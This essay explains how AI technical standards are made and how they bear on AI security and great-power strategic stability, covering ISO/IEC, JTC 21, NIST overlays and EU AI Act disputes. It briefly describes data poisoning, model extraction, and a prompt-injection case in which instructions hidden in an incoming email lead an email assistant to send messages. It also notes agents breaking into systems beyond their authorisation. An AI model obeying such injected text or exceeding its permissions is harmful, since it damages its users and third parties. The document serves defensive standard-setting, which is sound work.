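# Technical standards bodies, AI security and strategic stability

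## What standards are and what strategic stability means

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, run, describe or test something, meant for many parties to use repeatedly. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and how laptops join Wi-Fi networks, and standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence too. Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build up arms. The two subjects have become connected because leaders in the United States, China and Russia regard AI as a strategic technology, as Imbrie and Kania observe in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, and because some researchers see standards as a way to make it less dangerous without building new international institutions.

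### Standards, laws, policies and benchmarks

Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) reproduces the definition from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so a few members can remain unhappy. "Recognised body" is a little narrow for computing, where groups of companies often publish their own specifications, which the rest of the industry follows and engineers also call standards.

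HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* explains that Guide 2 has a wider term, "normative document", which covers standards, codes of practice and regulations. A regulation and a standard can therefore contain the same sentence, but the consequences of ignoring it differ. A law is binding because a state enacted it, while a standard is voluntary until a statute, a contract or a large customer makes it compulsory. An AI developer writes its own company policy and can change it at any time without anyone else's approval. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. It doesn't specify how high the score should be or what a developer must do if it is too low. A standard can adopt a benchmark and add those requirements.

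Standards also differ in subject. A product standard describes the product itself, for example by requiring that an AI system fail safely when it meets an input it cannot handle. A management-process standard describes how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation should manage its AI activities. A measurement standard specifies how to test. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, set up a group on AI for health that aimed to create standardised benchmarks for medical algorithms. Measurement standards deserve their own category for AI, because nobody can show that a system meets a robustness requirement until people agree on how to measure robustness. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) classes them as product standards, which is reasonable for products such as shipping containers.

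Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The lightest form is the firm's own declaration that it complies, which a regulator may later challenge. In certification, an outside party does the checking. It may also carry out periodic audits later, or investigate after a failure or a whistleblower's report.

### Why some standards hold by themselves

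Cihon's paper, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorts standards by the incentives of those meant to follow them. One group, which he calls network standards, covers cases where each user gains when others use the same thing, as with telephones. Game theorists call this a coordination game. For example, two laboratories that want to exchange models must each choose a file format. In the table, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's; all figures are illustrative.

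| | Lab B uses format X | Lab B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A uses format X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lab A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Lab A prefers X and Lab B prefers Y, so they may quarrel over the choice, and a committee may have to settle it. Once both have settled on X, though, Lab B gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it stays without anyone having to police the agreement.

Cihon's other group, enforced standards, deals with harm to outsiders, such as pollution. Suppose there are two labs, and a safety check on a risky experiment costs the lab that runs it 3 units. Each check lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, which is worth 2 units to each lab.

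| | Lab B runs the check | Lab B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A runs the check | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Lab A skips it | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A gains 1 by skipping the check, because it saves a cost of 3 and loses a benefit of 2. Lab B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had run the check. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a reward or penalty can change it in a way that good intentions at the drafting stage cannot. For example, if a certificate brings in business worth 2 to any lab that runs the check, and nothing to a lab that skips it, running the check becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does.

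Cihon's main example of such a reward is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Certification requires regular audits and can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries because firms wanted the reputation it brought. That is about nine times the number for ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, so a standard that needs enforcement can still spread widely. But the number of certificates measures adoption rather than environmental results, and Cihon concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

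The file format and the safety check differ partly in visibility. A partner who cannot open a file complains the same day, but few people outside a lab know that an experiment took place. Nobody buys the experiment either, and the delay from a careful check may give a competitor the lead. Cihon's general rule is that incentives get harder to arrange the further a practice is from an ordinary market transaction, and he expects that a safety standard for basic AI research will not appear without a deliberate effort by the AI community. The rule seems right, but the dilemma exists only where a lab loses more by being careful than it gains. If an accident would mostly wreck the lab that caused it, the lab would run the check unprompted.

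Security does not fit neatly into either table. Cihon lists ISO/IEC 27001 among the network standards, as a best practice that firms adopt for their own advantage, which is plausible for ordinary company data. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A developer will pay to protect its weights because they are a very valuable asset. But it does not bear the harm that a thief does to other people with the copy, so it will probably spend a lot on security, but less than the rest of the world would want.

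### Safety, security and *anquan*

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety work trying to prevent unintended harm and security work defending AI systems against malicious actors. Engineering standards make a similar distinction. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as keeping information confidential, intact and available. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) takes a useful rule from Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system.

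AI agents, programs that act on their own to carry out tasks, do not fit that rule neatly. When an agent breaks into a computer it had no permission to enter, the event is a safety failure because the system is harming its environment. But the computer's owner needs the same passwords, access controls and logs as against a human intruder. AI security therefore has to mean protecting AI systems, their weights and their surroundings against theft, tampering and misuse, including harm by agents that act outside their authorisation.

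In English, a switch from "safety" to "security" can signal a change of policy. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) took the new name as a sign of a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus. Chinese customarily uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Zhao, who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, points to three Chinese vehicle standards whose titles use "information *anquan*" in Chinese and "cybersecurity" in English.

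Zhao thinks that using *anquan* for both safety and security hides threats. In his example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. Their safety argument fails if there is a security threat, such as an attacker who could bypass the signature check on software updates and install a version that changes what the car's sensors count as an obstacle. A reviewer whose papers call everything an *anquan* problem may check only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. The example is hypothetical, and Zhao acknowledges that Chinese engineers know the difference between safety and security, but he says they have to work out which is meant from context each time. He proposes using *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from guarding and protection, for security in new technical writing, while laws and published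 standards keep their official names. He thinks the strongest objection is that usage is already settled.

The ambiguity is a more immediate problem in international texts, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". If two governments promise in Chinese to cooperate on AI *anquan*, the promise could cover sharing methods for finding dangerous faults in models or for keeping intruders away from them. A government might be willing to do one but not the other, so a translator who picks either English word is deciding, without authority, what the governments promised.

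### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why rivals who both prefer peace may still go to war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could build up into a reason to attack. The argument is also a chapter in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. The argument begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

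Schelling put numbers on this. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and simultaneous attack 0 to both. Even a successful attacker does worse than under peace, so neither side has a basic reason to start. Next he added a probability *P* that the other side attacks regardless, through madness, a misjudgement or a technical mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, and striking first is worth 0.5(1 − *P*). Waiting is better as long as *P* is below 0.5. If *h* stands for what a successful surprise gains the attacker and costs the victim, the general condition is

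*P* < 1 − *h*.

The bigger the advantage of striking first, the less suspicion it takes to start a war. At *h* = 0.9, any chance above one in ten that the other side will attack is enough.

When both players calculate, they hold still below the threshold and attack above it, without the gradual spiral of fear that might be expected. Schelling got that spiral only when he let people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation. His game also relates to the two tables above. While suspicion is low, peace resembles the common file format, since each side prefers it provided the other keeps to it. With *P* at 0.8 on both sides, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and only a binding agreement would help.

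*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) defines two kinds of stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Arms-race stability holds when neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that the opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis. Acton treats the two as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing missiles within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. According to Acton, he sent missiles to Cuba partly because of this news.

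Governments use the term more loosely. Acton reports three meanings, ranging from the absence of incentives to strike first or build up forces to a peaceful and harmonious world. American officials mostly use the narrowest, which is also close to a Soviet–American joint statement on arms talks, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025). Russian officials have broadened it to include conventional forces. Some Chinese scholars doubt that the term applies to China's relations with the United States, because they think stability requires a balance of power that did not exist when Acton wrote. Translating "strategic stability" accurately therefore does not ensure that governments mean the same thing by it.

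Critics such as Albert Wohlstetter complained that the concept makes war look like a misunderstanding, when states fight over politics. Acton grants that politics drives most conflict, but makes the more modest claim for crisis stability that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better if no state feels pressed to shoot first. That reply is convincing, and it also implies a limit on what any technical measure can achieve.

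These definitions concern nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends the idea to AI, and calls a relation between rivals stable when they see no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose one. The main surveillance risk it describes is that AI could help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles. This would increase the gain from striking first, and so affect whether Schelling's condition holds. The article acknowledges that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems and that evidence for an empirical judgement is lacking.

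Standards can affect the two quantities in that condition in different ways. Their content changes how secure systems are. A warning network or an AI model that is hard to steal, corrupt or switch off offers an attacker less, which lowers *h*, and it is less likely to raise a false alarm. Developing standards affects *P*, or at least each side's estimate of it, because engineers from rival states sit on the same committees and learn something about how the others work. Cihon hopes that this will build trust. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, argued that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first and can act on it even while distrusting each other thoroughly. Standards work can also make attack more rewarding, if a standard has a hidden weakness or if one side learns from the discussions where the other is vulnerable.

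## How an AI standard is made and who makes it

Engineers from rival states can learn about each other on a standards committee only if both sides have seats on it, and that depends on which organisation runs the committee. Some organisations give each country a vote, while others leave decisions to companies or individual engineers. The table lists the main organisations working on AI standards.

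| Organisation | Who decides | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Subcommittee SC 42 for AI, SC 27 for information security |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies of European countries | Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), for the EU's AI Act |
| ETSI | Companies, institutes and public authorities that join directly | Security of AI systems |
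| IEEE Standards Association | Individual engineers or companies, depending on the project | Ethics in design, procurement, robustness tests |
| IETF | Anyone who takes part, without formal votes | Internet protocols, including a format for websites' wishes about AI use of their content |
| ITU | Member states, with companies in a lesser role | Telecommunications, AI for health |
| TC260 in China | A committee under state supervision | National standards for cybersecurity, including AI |
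| Industry consortia | Member companies, sometimes with civil society groups | Benchmarks, labels for the origin of media, safety practices |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have the widest reach. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law-review article on AI governance, Mueller and Yoo (2025) put the two bodies' membership at 165 countries and credit them with the earliest coordinated effort at global AI standards. Their joint committee, JTC 1, has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017. Most define terms or set out how organisations should manage AI, and few specify how to test a model.

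A country's vote in ISO may be cast by a private body rather than its government. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit organisation, while the Chinese member is a state agency. Many delegates work for companies, and a multinational with offices in six countries can have employees in six delegations. The same is true at CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has no American or Chinese delegation, but an engineer at an American company's Dublin office can sit on it for Ireland.

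ETSI, which began in telecommunications, is the third standards body that the EU recognises. Companies join it directly, although national bodies vote on its formal European standards. Individual engineers may vote at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), where the subjects range from a process for handling ethical concerns during design to a robustness test for image recognition. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership. Anyone may join the mailing lists and three yearly meetings where it does its work, and the chair of each group judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus".

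Governments have more control at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where member states have the final say, and in China, where TC260 writes national cybersecurity standards under the supervision of state agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration. TC260's members include Chinese companies and research institutes. National and international work overlap. According to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, China's market regulator said in November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI whose development China had led.

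Industry consortia can work faster because they have fewer people to satisfy. MLCommons develops benchmarks for AI systems, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes specifications for certifying where a photograph or video came from. Sometimes a standard emerges without a consortium. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, a software platform from the chip company Nvidia, which became close to indispensable for training advanced models because so many developers used it.

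### NIST and its agent initiative

The name of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is misleading here, because NIST is a US government laboratory and has no members who vote on AI standards. It issues some standards of its own, mainly cryptographic ones for federal agencies, but for AI it publishes voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework, develops tests and sends staff to other organisations' committees. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the American government dropped "safety" from the name, a few months after the British government did the same with its own institute.

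In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for agents that are widely adopted with confidence, operate securely on behalf of users, and work smoothly with one another. Industry continues to lead the development of the standards. NIST hosts technical meetings and carries out gap analyses, which compare existing standards with those developers need, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The initiative also has an openly national purpose, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

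The initiative's products are therefore inputs to standards. A gap analysis may show that no common method exists for an agent to prove whose instructions it is following, but a consortium or a body such as the IETF still has to write one and persuade developers to use it. This makes the initiative hard to judge by counting documents. It succeeds if other organisations publish specifications that they would have written later, or not at all, without it.

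Its aims also differ in how much help they need. Getting agents to work together is a coordination problem of the kind that Cihon's network standards solve, and companies have reason to solve it themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools, spread across the industry after the AI developer Anthropic published it in late 2024. Companies have less incentive to secure agents, because a badly secured agent can do much of its damage to people who are not its maker's customers. If meetings produce only what participants already wanted, they will probably produce protocols for connecting agents sooner than limits on what those agents can do.

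### From proposal to publication

Suppose the Dutch national body wants an international standard on how AI developers should record access to their model weights. It sends SC 27 a proposal with a title, a scope and usually an outline. The subcommittee's participating members, which are the national bodies that have agreed to work actively on its projects rather than only observe, vote on whether to start. Approval requires a majority in favour and a promise from several members to supply experts, so that the committee doesn't approve a popular project that has no one to write it.

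A working group then prepares a working draft. Its experts come from the national bodies but give their own views, and much of the argument happens at this stage, over single words. One expert may want developers to review the access records "regularly", and another may want a review every 24 hours. "Regularly" is vague enough that a company can claim to comply after almost any review. An auditor can check for a review every 24 hours, but that requirement may be expensive for a small developer and pointless for a model that nobody has accessed for months.

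When the working group is reasonably satisfied, the text becomes a committee draft and goes to all participating members. They send written comments, often hundreds, each with a proposed change. The working group has to answer every comment, and the committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus. A stubborn minority can hold a draft at this stage for another round or two of comments.

The enquiry draft comes next and goes to every national body in the organisation, including those that took no part in the work. JSA, the Japanese standards association, sets out the voting rule in its explanation of a 2026 resolution by ISO's Technical Management Board. To pass, a draft needs the support of at least two thirds of the participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count, so a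 country with a political objection must also give a technical reason for its negative vote to count.

Suppose 30 participating members vote on the access-record standard, 21 for and 9 against. With 70 per cent in favour, the draft passes the first test. Six other national bodies also vote, five for and one against. That makes 10 negatives among 36 votes, or 27.8 per cent, which is above the limit of a quarter, so the draft fails. If one of the ten had voted in favour, the negatives would have been exactly a quarter and the draft would have passed.

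If only participating members vote, the second test is always harder to pass, because it requires 75 per cent support. The first test matters when many other countries vote, because it stops them from outvoting the participating members, which worked on the draft. Suppose 19 of the 30 participating members are in favour and 20 other countries all vote yes. Only 11 of the 50 votes, or 22 per cent, are negative, so the draft passes the second test. But it fails the first, because only 63 per cent of participating members support it.

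AI security complicates the count because it falls between two subcommittees, SC 42 for AI and SC 27 for security. They can set up a joint working group with one of them in the lead, but all the committees involved must reach consensus before the draft moves to enquiry. In the ballot, JSA explains, the first test counts only the participating members of the lead committee, while members of the other committee count towards the second. If SC 42 led our project, a country that belonged only to SC 27 could help to block the draft by voting against it, but its vote in favour could not make up for a lack of support among SC 42's members. A country that belongs to both has to settle any disagreement among its own experts and submit a single position.

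After a successful enquiry, the working group deals with the remaining comments. If it makes technical changes, a final draft goes to another vote under the same two tests. ISO and IEC then publish the standard and sell copies. The whole process commonly takes two or three years, during which AI developers may release several generations of models.

An organisation that JTC 1 has approved for the purpose can use a quicker route. It submits a finished specification, and national bodies vote on it without going through the earlier drafts. This suits consortia, which can write quickly among themselves and seek international status afterwards. But countries outside the consortium first see the text when most of the choices in it are already hard to reverse.

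The rules changed during 2026. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that a common rulebook would be published on 1 July and take effect on 5 October, replacing the existing Directives and the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1. People who work on AI standards had the most to gain, because JTC 1 belongs to both ISO and IEC and had its own supplement.

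### The delays in JTC 21

European standards follow a similar path, with a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national members. The difference for JTC 21 is that the European Commission requests harmonised standards from the European bodies and checks the results. If the Commission accepts a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

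CEN and CENELEC created the committee JTC 21 in June 2021, and the European Commission sent its first formal request for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. According to the Commission's revised request, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so for more than a year the committee was writing detailed requirements to support a law whose text was not final. The committee missed the first request's deadline of 30 April 2025.

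Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Using the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, would have saved time, but the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had found the standard unsuitable because it and the Act differ over what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk well, for example by insuring itself against lawsuits, without making its product any safer.

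JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard, and it had trouble with the others too. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together. These were serious faults in standards that were supposed to be nearly finished. The drafters at least learned from the review what the Commission wanted, which may have spared them a rejection at the end.

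In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up standard-setting. A small group of experts was to finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry could be published without the separate formal vote. Both measures save time by removing a check. Fewer people take part in the last round of drafting, and a national body that objects to changes made after the enquiry can no longer vote against them.

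If the committee's standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" to replace them. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was "concerned by the delay" but had no plans to do this yet, and was considering guidance to fill the gaps instead. Guidance is quicker to produce, but a provider that follows it does not get the presumption of conformity, so it offers less legal certainty than a standard would.

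At the time of that reply, the Commission had not cited any standards for the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reported on 2 December 2026 that the first standard cited was EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard that replaced ISO/IEC 42001. The citation came about three and a half years after the first request. The request also covers Articles 10 to 15 of the Act, which include data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. EN 18286 deals with how a company organises itself, so companies still had no cited standard on how well an AI system must resist an attack.

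### What "industry-led" means in practice

ISO, CEN and most other standards bodies do not pay the people who write standards. Employers pay their salaries and travel, often for years, and national bodies may charge a fee for taking part. A large technology company can afford to keep several engineers on several committees, while a university department or a charity may manage to send one person to some of the meetings. Industry can therefore be strongly represented even if no rule favours it.

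The EU tries to correct this by subsidising four organisations that represent groups with less money. The European Commission reports their average annual grants for all standards work, of which AI is only a part. The consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, received €1.65 million under a different type of grant. The total is about €4.2 million. The Commission says the grants cover most of the organisations' costs, but concedes that the length of the process, the expense of participation and a lack of skills still hold them back.

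The funding has given most of these organisations an active role in JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important the Commission requested. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They comment on drafts and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

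The Commission holds no official statistics on how many of JTC 21's experts work for industry. The online platform the committee uses shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. In March 2025 the inclusiveness group sent the experts a questionnaire, and according to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the total. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the committee.

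The two claims can both be true. The experts described themselves in the questionnaire, and one who answered "independent" may be a consultant who works alone but whose main client is an AI company. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because an engineer who drafts a clause and defends it every week has more effect on the result than five people who read it once at the enquiry. The figure is still evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that only industry is present.

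It matters for security whether the companies that build the most advanced models take part, because they know best how people attack such models and how well existing defences work. Nobody outside JTC 21 can check this properly while participants' employers stay secret. The developers do cooperate openly elsewhere, through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to identify best practices for developing large models safely and securely. A small group can discuss sensitive weaknesses that no company would describe in front of 30 national delegations. But the Forum's members would have to follow the practices it recommends, and outsiders have no vote on them.

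### Private standards and the charge of capture

An industry captures a standard when the companies that the standard should constrain gain control of what it requires. Mueller and Yoo, legal researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, accept that this is a danger in AI but still think that private, voluntary standards are the most promising way to govern it. They argue that an ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and inexpensive to enforce, but that these goals conflict. Public consultation takes time, for example, and the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have a financial interest in the answer. They borrow the term "nirvana fallacy" from the economist Harold Demsetz for the mistake of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an ideal that nobody could build. They say that private standards should instead be compared with government regulation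 as it actually works.

They think governments have a poor record of choosing technology. Their most striking example is the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting communications that the American government promoted in the 1990s. Its design included spare keys so that police could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze revealed serious flaws in it. Few people adopted the chip, and the government gave it up within a few years. If it had been compulsory, everyone would have had to use it despite the flaws.

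Voluntary standards, by contrast, have to win users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won. The organisations that write standards compete too, and one that becomes complacent loses its participants. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, became frustrated with the slow pace of the IETF in the mid-1990s, so he and other browser developers left to form the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo compare this to residents moving to a town with better services.

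This is a good argument for standards like Wi-Fi, because users can tell within minutes whether a connection is slow, and a company that makes slow devices loses sales. It is much weaker for standards that protect third parties, such as those on guarding model weights, because buyers have little reason to choose the stricter of two standards. Developers who are free to leave a committee because it is slow are also free to leave because it is about to require something expensive.

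The Clipper Chip is also an ambiguous example. It shows that a government can choose badly, but an outsider's published analysis exposed the mistake. A private committee can make the same kind of mistake, and if it works in secret, it may take longer to discover it. Mueller and Yoo might not disagree, since they defend open processes with many kinds of participant and think that careful design and government support can limit capture. Their argument therefore depends on how open the standards bodies really are.

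JTC 21 is not very open. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations that take part. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal a speaker's identity or employer without consent, unless the official minutes include it. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to involve more people in the work, warns readers that all current projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details. Members of the public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of its choices.

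Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group reasoned that if a standard is law, citizens should be able to see who is writing it.

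The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the judgments do not apply to drafts, minutes or lists of experts. It added that publishing the preparatory work would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and the committee needs their knowledge.

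The last point is correct, but it is an argument against excluding companies, and the campaigners mostly wanted disclosure. A committee can keep engineers who work for companies and still publish their employers' names. The IETF has written much of the internet's technical basis on public mailing lists, so good engineering doesn't require secrecy. However, the IETF gives its documents away, while the members of CEN and CENELEC sell theirs. This strengthens the commercial objection, although it applies to draft texts and hardly at all to a list of participants. The legal answer also has a drawback, because the public gains the right to read the standard only when it can no longer influence it.

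The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about the EU's institutions. Private organisations such as CEN are outside her remit, so she had to ask what the Commission could do about them. Anjinho (2025) opened the inquiry in September with questions about how the Commission monitors the work on AI standards. The written answers did not resolve the matter, and in April Anjinho (2026) called for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require the standards bodies to be more transparent during drafting.

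The European Ombudsman gave her conclusion on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission has some influence over how CEN and CENELEC work because it decides whether to cite their standards, but the Ombudsman cannot force it to comply with her request. The request also came too late to affect the drafting of EN 18286, but the Commission had yet to cite any of the other standards it had asked for, including those on cybersecurity.

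## What AI security standards require and what certification proves

Several finished standards, drafts and research reports cover parts of AI security, so companies that want to secure an AI system do not have to wait for the EU's cybersecurity standard. The table shows the status of the main documents in late 2026.

| Document | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI activities | Published in December 2023 |
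| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for managing information security | Current edition from 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats specific to AI | Enquiry draft in 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Published in December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act | Working draft in early 2026, no citation by December |
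| NIST control overlays | Security controls selected for particular kinds of AI system | Partial discussion draft, January 2026 |
| NIST work on agent identity | Principles for identifying agents and limiting their access | Ten tenets in October 2026, practice guide to follow |
| RAND security levels | Measures for protecting model weights, graded by attacker | Research report from 2024 |

### From management systems to baseline requirements

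*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001 and adds 38 controls under nine objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses controls, checks whether they work and improves them. If a system could seriously affect people or society, the company must assess that impact too. But law, contracts or circumstances, rather than the standard, determine which risks are too high, so two companies can both meet the standard and have very different levels of security.

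ISO/IEC 27001 deals with security more directly. It lists 93 controls, from screening staff to separating test systems from live ones. A company applies the controls its risk assessment calls for and must justify leaving out the rest. The managers responsible for a risk may also accept whatever risk remains after the controls are applied. A laboratory could record that it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service, have a manager accept that risk, and still meet the standard.

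Most of those controls would suit any company that uses computers. ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to cover attacks that exploit the way AI systems work. In data poisoning, for instance, an attacker plants false examples in the training data so that the model learns something harmful. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers, without needing access to the original weights. The document offers guidance on detecting and reducing such threats but sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it.

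ETSI EN 304 223, which was developed from a British government code of practice, sets requirements under 13 principles that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Many of its provisions use "shall", which makes them mandatory for anyone claiming to follow the standard. For example, developers must keep separate environments for building and tuning models, give an AI system access to other systems only as far as its function requires, and have a tested plan for incidents. The standard is more specific than a management standard, but it is a baseline for every kind of developer and does not specify how capable an attacker the separate environments should withstand. The European Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

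prEN 18282 is the draft standard written for the Act. It was not yet open for public enquiry in early 2026, and its text was confidential, so in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) could only describe its scope and infer from the Act what it would have to contain. They expect it to require limits on an agent's permissions that do not depend on the model. For example, an email assistant that has been told not to send messages may still send one if an attacker writes a cunning enough instruction into an incoming email, but it cannot do so if its account has no permission to send.

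Nannini and colleagues also found that the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late to influence the working draft. The Act may be a bigger limitation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or behaviour. This wording describes intruders, but not an agent that goes beyond its task on its own.

### NIST's control overlays and agent identities

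NIST's project on securing AI systems is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The project still covers ordinary AI systems. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection of those controls with advice for a particular use. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

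In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It uses two examples, a system that forecasts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. The outline's first sample control is least privilege, which means giving each user, service and model only the access it needs. Another is preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. Under the catalogue, an organisation that adopts this control must test for exfiltration but can decide how often, so one company could test every week and another every two years.

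The outline assumes that the organisation already has the controls NIST recommends for systems of "moderate" impact, where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline is reasonable for an AI system that predicts when a pump will fail, but it would be too low for the weights of a model that could help someone carry out major cyberattacks. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption, and the overlay for developers may use a different one.

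A laboratory needs that overlay most, but NIST scheduled it after those for predictive and generative AI. A full public draft of the predictive overlay was due by the end of June 2026, but in late October the project's page still listed only the January outline. NIST (2025) also said that a mapping between the catalogue and its guidance for AI developers was waiting for resources. NIST plans to finish all the overlays in 2027.

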